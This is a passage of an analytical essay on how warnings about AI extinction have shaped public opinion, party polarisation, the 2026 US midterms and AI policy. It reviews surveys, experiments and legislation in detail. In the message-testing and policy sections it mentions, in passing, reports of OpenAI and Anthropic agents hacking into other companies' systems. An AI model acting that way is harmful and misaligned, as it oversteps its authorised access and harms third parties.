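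The evidence on institutions is mixed. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. But President Biden's executive order that autumn also covered fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs. Funding also continued for groups that work on present harms. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Foundations plan their grants well ahead, so this rules out only a quick and drastic loss of funding.

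### Which warnings people find persuasive

Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believe about AI, but campaigners also want to know which beliefs would make someone sign a petition or phone a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on October 20 and 21, 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the one that would do most to make them act and the one that would do least.

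Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The four researchers work in advocacy and communications, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to press for regulation. They have an interest in showing that the right campaign would succeed. But they also take the danger of extinction seriously and say that warnings of it moved them to act, so the result was probably not the one they hoped for.

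The paper claims more for its method than a ranking of messages, which is all the method produces. Someone who would make a phone call after reading any of the 18 messages still has to choose one as the weakest, and so does someone who would ignore them all. Existential risk could therefore rank last and still persuade many people. Each theme's result also depends on very few sentences. One message about mental health, in which a person says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the result for its whole theme. Different sentences about extinction might have scored better.

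Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low score: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they respond weakly to dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI. The first explanation is doubtful even for health warnings. It comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death and found support for none.

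The third explanation has better support, though from research on other subjects. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story with an AI system about how a distant problem would affect their own lives. The problem was a long wait for a medical specialist because of cuts in science funding in one experiment (1,007 people), and a cyberattack on satellites in the other (894 people). Both times, the personal story made the problem feel closer than an expert's ready-made story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The gain in policy support over the ready-made story varied more, at 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Compared with writing a story about something unrelated, the gain for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance. Someone might therefore come to feel that superintelligence threatens her own children without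 becoming more supportive of a treaty.

#### A longer argument

A one-sentence message is a poor test of an argument that normally takes a book to make. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case for expecting extinction, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. They surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who answered both times.

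The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad and permanent rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven wide ranges and a few of them moving up one range was enough to shift the median. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

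For this question, respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so even someone confident that a treaty would prevent the disaster could answer 70%. After an hour of bad news, the audience was also slightly more likely to agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority, with agreement rising from 93% to 96% and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Their answers did not suggest that they had come to see the problem as beyond help.

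The study has obvious weaknesses. It had no control group, participants had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about half the audience is missing from the results, and one of the researchers gave the talk. Some participants may have raised their answers out of politeness, though the survey was anonymous. A long argument can probably persuade interested newcomers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

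Campaigners have also tried raising more familiar problems before they mention catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the consultancy held in July and August 2026. It recommends a message that starts with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then turns to the OpenAI agents that attacked other computer systems, and then to future catastrophe. Engagious says this sequence built support for safety rules among conservative and liberal men and women. This fits the finding that concrete harms are more persuasive, but focus groups are small, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the order mattered.

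### Jobs, anger and withdrawal

Campaigns that warn of job losses may also make people less politically engaged. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. More respondents thought AI destroys jobs than thought it creates them. Those who expected job losses were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in politics concerning technology, even after controlling for politics, background and attitudes to technology.

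A survey cannot show whether pessimism about AI leads to distrust of politicians, since people who already distrust politicians may expect the worst from AI too. Granulo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, and others read about the reverse. Those who read about job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's future. ScienceBlog calls the British effect "very large" but gives no figure.

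Because the comparison was with a cheerful scenario rather than a neutral one, the good news may have caused part of the gap by making people more willing to take part. The scenarios were also about work, and a forecast of extinction might affect people differently. Still, this is the clearest experimental sign so far that a gloomy forecast about AI can make people withdraw from politics, and the same forecast did best in the American message test.

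Trippenbach and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their focus groups, where people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of them as a political matter. They assumed it was up to them to retrain, so in Witte's terms they felt the threat but had a private remedy in mind.

Other research points the other way. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that 37.5% of respondents expected AI to replace workers' skills, reduce jobs and wages, and benefit only companies. These people favoured policies that would slow the adoption of AI, such as taxing and regulating it. Both results could be right, since someone can want the government to tax robots and still see no point in going to a meeting about it. If so, fear about jobs would lead people to vote for restrictions more readily than to campaign for them.

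Nobody yet knows why the scenario had this effect. The study did not examine the psychological mechanism, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. Helplessness could explain it, but so could anger at a political system that seems to have let the job losses happen. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a press release from his university in Munich, Granulo suggests telling people that AI's future "is not predetermined" and that democratic choices can shape it. It would be sensible to test this approach.

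### Adding hope, or taking it away

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, posted on a forum of the effective altruism movement, describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans that comes close to such a test. Three groups each read a different version of an article, and a fourth was the control. Every version explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. One version focused only on the risks, one was more optimistic, and one mixed the two.

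The frightening version raised people's estimate of the risk the most. All three versions increased support for regulating AI compared with the control group. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful version, apparently in part because they thought regulation would work better and found the article more credible. The frightening version had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Both fear and hope made people more likely to say they would look for more information and discuss the subject.

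These results give some support to both sides of the older dispute. Fear without much hope still raised support for regulation, as Tannenbaum and colleagues would expect, and the hopeful article seems to have worked partly by raising belief in a remedy, as Witte's model predicts. But the differences in support for regulation between the three versions were small enough to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, an experiment will miss a real difference of 0.1 standard deviations about three times out of four, so hope may have a modest advantage that this study was too small to confirm.

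The optimistic version was also more cheerful than the frightening one, and readers may respond to a cheerful tone without becoming more confident that a treaty could succeed. No published experiment seems to have varied only whether superintelligence is presented as inevitable. To do that, researchers would have to give everyone the same description of the danger, then tell half of them that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does and the other half that governments have yet to decide. Within each half, some would also read about a feasible remedy, such as an international limit on computing power that inspectors could check. The researchers could then invite everyone to donate part of their fee to a campaign, and contact them again a month later.

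Such a study would need about 800 people in each of its four groups to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the remedy's effects on the two halves. A polling company could easily run a study of that size. Until somebody does, Amodei's claim that belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling rests on the theory and on individual stories like those of the resigned specialists described earlier.

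### From answers to actions

Researchers studying AI warnings have measured almost nothing but opinions and stated intentions, recorded within minutes of reading something. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their outcomes, but the results in their article are about beliefs. In the American message test, people judged which sentence would make them act but did not have to act.

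Answers of this kind are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles on frightening messages about vaccines. The messages generally improved attitudes and intentions and made people more likely to talk about vaccination. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found the same uptake for both.

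In a climate study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and many colleagues tested eleven short interventions on nearly 60,000 people in 63 countries. Presenting gloomy facts about the climate increased people's willingness to share information on social media more than any other intervention did. Participants could also do a tedious task to get real trees planted, but none of the interventions, including the gloomy facts, made them do more of it.

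Sharing takes a second, while the tree task took patience. If warnings about AI work in the same way, they will spread widely among people who do nothing else about the danger. The huge audience for Jacob Coxon's resignation posts would then be a poor indication of how many people are ready to campaign. The comparison with climate change may not hold, though. Most people in the climate experiment had heard such warnings for decades, whereas many people are hearing the argument about superintelligence for the first time, and newcomers changed most at Harvard.

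A ten-minute experiment with a single exposure also reveals little about how people respond to alarming news about AI every week for three years. The effects of the articles could accumulate, or people could get used to them. People could also believe each warning a little more but feel a little less able to do anything about it, so their fear would rise while their activity fell. Small effects can still matter in a large population. A message that turned one adult in a thousand into an active campaigner would produce more than 250,000 campaigners in the United States, but a survey of 1,000 people could not detect that change.

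### Is the public more worried about extinction?

Survey answers about AI risk depend heavily on the question. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that 70% agreed. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence. Because the two groups are so different, the gap doesn't mean that worry fell between the surveys.

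People can also agree with that sentence while feeling very little fear. They insure their houses without expecting a fire, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may well want governments to reduce it. So the 70% is compatible with the p(doom) survey reported in PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*.

Worry about AI seems to have been fairly steady up to the autumn of 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues reviewed several polls and found about 60% of people concerned about losing control of AI, with no strong sign that worry about extinction was growing. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the one-sentence statement appeared in May 2023 and hardly changed at the time of the Bletchley summit. A smaller rise in these searches in August 2025 coincided with a much bigger surge in searches about AI and suicide, after news coverage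 of the death of a 16-year-old boy in California. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose then, but had not risen after any of the warnings about extinction.

Polls in 2026 found a good deal of worry about AI, but their questions were about things other than extinction. Harm to the political process became the first AI-related fear to enter the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey. In a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters polled in June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which people might want simply as a precaution. The CBS News poll of September 2026 came closest to asking about extinction,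 and found that most people worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative. It began about a week after Coxon's posts, but its wording differs from that of the 2023 poll, so comparing the two cannot show whether his warning, or the three years of warnings before it, made Americans more afraid of extinction.

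## Whether AI is dividing the public by party

Disagreement about AI, division by party and hostility between the parties are three different things. Suppose a country has two equally large parties, and half of all voters want to slow AI down. If that includes half of each party's voters, nobody could guess a voter's opinion from her party. If it includes 90% of one party and 10% of the other, the total is the same but opinion now follows party. Even then, the two sides may regard each other as mistaken rather than as enemies.

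### How much Americans disagree

Most Americans agree that AI needs more control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

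People disagree much more about what to give up for AI regulation. In a Politico poll described in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that voters also split, 51% to 49%, over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act alone.

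Experts are especially divided over extinction. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from podcast interviews and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. For extinction, 82% of the pairs were incompatible, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about jobs may both be right, for example, if AI creates work but also puts truck drivers out of work.

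### The gap between the parties

The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question asked. The table adds results from YouGov (2026), Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All the polls date from 2026.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
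| Fox News, May 15–18 | Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Fox News, May 15–18 | The US should coordinate with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
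| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September 24–28 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Navigator Research, published October 21 | AI needs more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |

Among the people who answered both Annenberg questions, the parties were 5 points apart on whether AI will do harm and 22 points apart on whether the government has done too little about it. A Republican president leads that government, so Democrats may have been judging him as well as his AI policy.

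YouGov and AP-NORC asked nearly the same question four months apart and found partisan gaps of 5 and 22 points, respectively. Their samples and wording differed, so the two polls can't establish that the gap changed. Between the polls, AI executives called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one, and Republicans may have moved toward his position. Annenberg asked its question about regulation in the winter and again in the summer, and the gap barely changed, from 24 points to 22.

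Pew has the longest series. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |

In 2021, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, and the gap between the parties was twice as large as in 2026, when Democrats were more worried. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties have hardly changed. If liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans keep moving apart, the gap between the parties could soon be larger than it was in 2021.

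The change of president in January 2025 probably explains some of this. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI, while the figures for trust in the European Union were almost the reverse. The change of president can't explain everything, because Republican concern had already begun to fall in 2024, under President Biden.

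Opinion on data centres has shifted in a less partisan way. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to building one nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, narrowing the gap between the parties from 18 points to 15.

### An experiment with political speeches

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. Party leaders in the United States, Germany and Italy rarely mentioned it on Facebook or in their election programmes. Yet among participants who read no speech, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

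Battiston and colleagues registered the experiment in advance and ran it from October 10 to November 4, 2024, with 11,418 people in the three countries. Some read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, who promised new jobs and policies to promote AI in the optimistic speech, predicted job losses and promised to protect workers in the pessimistic one, and combined the two in the balanced one. Participants could then choose one of three real Change.org petitions that matched the speeches, or none. The table gives each speech's effect in percentage points, compared with reading no speech.

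| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Willing to sign the optimistic petition | Willing to sign the pessimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | No clear change | −2.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −3.4 | No clear change |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI changes what people want from government but makes them less willing to act. This holds for the optimistic and balanced speeches. The pessimistic speech, which most resembles a warning, raised demand for intervention the most and had no clear effect on willingness to sign.

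The speeches also reduced polarisation, because they mostly weakened people's existing beliefs. The pessimistic speech, for example, raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. One exception was that the pessimistic speech made people over 65 more willing to sign the pessimistic petition, by 7.7 points. In a follow-up about two months later, the speeches' effects on policy preferences had vanished.

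By polarisation, Battiston and colleagues mean people choosing the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one, which measures disagreement rather than alignment with party. The fictitious politician belonged to no party, and 84% of participants saw no political slant in the survey. The speeches were also about jobs rather than extinction. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a well-known party politician, such as Donald Trump, talks about AI.

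Other researchers expect a partisan fight over AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes in more detail the *Causal Beliefs* study, which found that people who expect AI to replace workers favour restricting it. The researchers surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada and sorted them into four groups by what they thought AI would do to jobs, prices and products. Those beliefs aligned with existing party preferences, and the researchers warned that ambitious politicians could easily exploit this.

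The two findings are compatible, because voters' beliefs may already lean in partisan directions without dividing them much until party leaders take sides. Battiston and colleagues suggest that leaders kept quiet because the public was moderate and nobody knew who would win or lose from AI. Leaders had less reason to keep quiet by November 2026, when 56% of voters in exit polling called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

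### Insults and their history

Hostility is easiest to find among people who argue about AI for a living, and the words they use for each other are older than the dispute. In the 2000s, "doomers" were people who expected civilisation to collapse as oil ran short, and some used the word for themselves. Around 2018, "doomer" became the name of an internet cartoon of a despairing young man, and people soon applied it to climate pessimists. AI enthusiasts started using the word after the extinction warnings of 2023, and journalists paired it with "boomers", meaning the optimists.

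"Accelerationist" began as a criticism and became a label people used with pride. The British theorist Benjamin Noys popularised it around 2010 to criticise thinkers who wanted to escape capitalism by speeding it up. In 2022, pseudonymous posters on Twitter founded "effective accelerationism" and called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but he also called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

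These camps do not divide along party lines. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has dismissed warnings as "doomer" stories, while Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

It is much less clear whether ordinary voters feel any of this hostility. Pollsters measure hostility between parties by asking people how warmly they feel toward the other party's supporters, or how they would feel if their child married one. They could ask people who want an AI slowdown similar questions about people who don't, but the party polls above measure opinions about AI and the government instead. Those polls suggest that much of the public's distrust is of politicians, since 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do better, the Los Angeles Times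 reported. Many supporters of both parties also distrust companies. In a poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025).

### Rival money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules. Public First, which Anthropic helps fund, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First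 at least $63 million.

The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, have each supported candidates from both parties. Leading the Future has one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. The networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, which wants tougher rules, opposed a Democrat in California and a Republican in Montana, and both candidates lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

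The donors' other spending was more partisan. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife $50 million, both mostly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. Democrats made an issue of this money, and their candidates in Texas and Ohio also campaigned on voters' unease about data centres. After the election, Representative Greg Casar said that the new Democratic majority in the House must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Even voters who know little about AI can easily choose a side when they hear that one party takes the industry's money while the other attacks it.

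The election results are a poor test of what voters think about AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted twelve competitive races decided by November 4, and the side with cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of them. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so many of the Republicans backed by that money would probably have lost anyway. Winning percentages are also a poor guide, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. At least 41 of its 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17.

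Both networks also did most of their spending before the parties faced each other. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries and, shortly before the election, only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

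Some alliances cross party lines for reasons other than money. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors joined Democrats in opposing them, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). Governors of either party have a reason to protect their states' powers, whatever they think about superintelligence.

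### Warnings or party cues?

People may divide by party over AI because talk of catastrophe appeals more to one side, or because they follow their leaders. A sign of where a party stands, such as a senator's endorsement, is called a party cue.

Party gaps on questions about catastrophe are generally not among the widest, as we would expect them to be if the catastrophic content were responsible for the division. In April 2025, Eichen and colleagues found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten humanity's future. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that 84% of Democratic voters and 83% of Republican voters agreed that developers should not build AI until they can control it.

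The gap is much wider when a question names politicians. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. People may answer such a question out of party loyalty, but the 65-point gap was still the smallest among the survey's eight issues. The gap was at least 75 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

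Local politicians also seem to have divided over regulation early. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were less supportive of regulating AI than Democratic ones. In those years, Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters. This fits the idea that politicians divide first and voters follow, but worrying about AI is not the same as supporting regulation, and a worried Republican may distrust regulators.

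However, Democratic leaders did not always take a position before their voters did, so politicians may sometimes be following voters. In December 2025, 56% of Democratic voters in the Demand Progress poll wanted their leaders to fight Republican efforts to block state AI laws, but Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had avoided taking a position.

Apocalyptic framing could also increase hostility without changing how opinion divides by party. Someone who thinks her opponents' policy will kill everyone, or that delaying AI as they propose amounts to murder, has more reason to hate them than someone who thinks their policy will raise electricity bills. Warnings can also become party cues. If voters come to associate talk of extinction with Anthropic, and Anthropic with Democrats, Republicans may reject the next warning because of who they think is behind it.

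An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would write two warnings of equal length, one about extinction and one about fraud and lost jobs, and randomly attribute each to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or a scientist with no known party. If party cues cause the division, the gap between Democratic and Republican readers should change with the speaker for both warnings. If apocalyptic framing causes it, the extinction warning should produce the wider gap even when it comes from the scientist. Both could be true, for instance if the gap were widest when a Democrat warned of extinction. The researchers should also ask how readers feel about people who disagree with them, since a warning might affect hostility but not opinions.

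With about 800 Democrats and 800 Republicans reading each version, or 9,600 people in all, the study would have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the party gap between any two versions. Battiston and colleagues recruited more people than that. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment about AI.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar experiment from 2013 on oil drilling and immigration, in which James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus varied the strength of the arguments for and against a policy and what participants learned about the parties' positions. When participants read that the parties were far apart, they tended to follow their own party even if its argument was weaker. Otherwise they tended to side with the stronger argument. If people respond to AI the same way, a strong argument about superintelligence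 will persuade fewer members of the opposing party once voters see the issue as partisan.

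## What warnings and inevitability claims have done to AI policy

Politicians in several countries now repeat warnings about superintelligence, but no country seems to have passed a law that would stop anyone from building it. The influence of the warnings is hard to measure because most came soon after a new model, a hacking incident or some other event that might have led politicians to act anyway. An official who quotes a warning has clearly come across it, but a policy that merely follows a warning may have been planned beforehand.

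### The 2023 statements and the Bletchley summit

The clearest evidence that a warning reached policymakers is a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023, she repeated the Center for AI Safety's words about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). But the Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, so the Center's 2023 statement cannot have prompted that law.

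Britain's case is less clear. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the Bletchley Park summit on June 7, 2023, eight days after the statement appeared. But he had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, and in April his government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute in November. The statement may have helped turn a domestic project into an international summit, but it does not explain why Britain started the project. The open letter of March 2023 and the release of ChatGPT both came before the funding, so the timing does not show which of them, if either, prompted it.

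O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, argued before the summit that talk of superintelligence was already distorting policy. He thought a summit about "safety" would neglect privacy, work and human rights. He also criticised the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House that summer, because they applied only to models more powerful than any then available and largely excused products already on sale. That limit is better evidence of harm than the summit's name, but O'Shaughnessy adds that companies like OpenAI had lobbied for such a limit. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer rules for products they haven't built yet, whatever politicians believe about extinction.

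The United States announced its own AI safety institute during the week of the summit. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At a later summit in the series, held in India in February 2026, the leader of the US delegation advocated rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

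### The 2025 call for a ban

No government seems to have adopted the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. The think tank pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced more than $53 billion in investment and a plan to reach superintelligence.

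Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 4, 2026, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts came four days later, so they cannot have prompted the bill. The 2025 statement might have, but it allowed for lifting the ban later, whereas the bill would outlaw superintelligence permanently, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. The sponsors could also have been responding to voters, since Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe.

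The bill has not passed. It will lapse if it is still pending when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### The employees' letter and the White House accord

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* explains that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in case people needed them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By the next day, Fortune (2026) reported, more than 1,200 employees had signed, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to The AI Daily Brief, Nate Soares called the letter "decent by 2024 standards", while others asked why the signatories didn't simply stop.

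In September, the US government took two steps that resemble parts of what the letter requested. It moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote to his November essay. Then, on September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of oversight: controls on each model, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Its text allows the measures to be made law later.

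Amodei had publicly asked for outside evaluators on September 12, so the accord may owe something to him. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) says that such alarming developments turned the companies' policy essays into an urgent political fight. These events may have frightened both the employees who signed the letter and the officials who negotiated the accord. If so, the accord could have been much the same without the letter.

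### Amodei's plan and Burnham's pact

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published the outline of a law for frontier AI companies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its main provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
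- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) puts the waiting period at about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. It describes the last provision as a power to stop models that reach a certain capability level without safeguards to match.

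Congress was already discussing some of these ideas before the November essay, though Amodei's earlier warnings may have contributed. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require independent audits of large developers. Before the election, senators from both parties were negotiating a government power to block unsafe models, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which cites Reuters.

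The plan's prospects depend on the Democrats, who take over both chambers in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Congress is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

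So far the plan has changed only Anthropic's conduct. The company is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, Mynavi News reports.

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave a speech calling for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article. The timing makes it unlikely that the essay prompted the speech, though months of earlier warnings could have.

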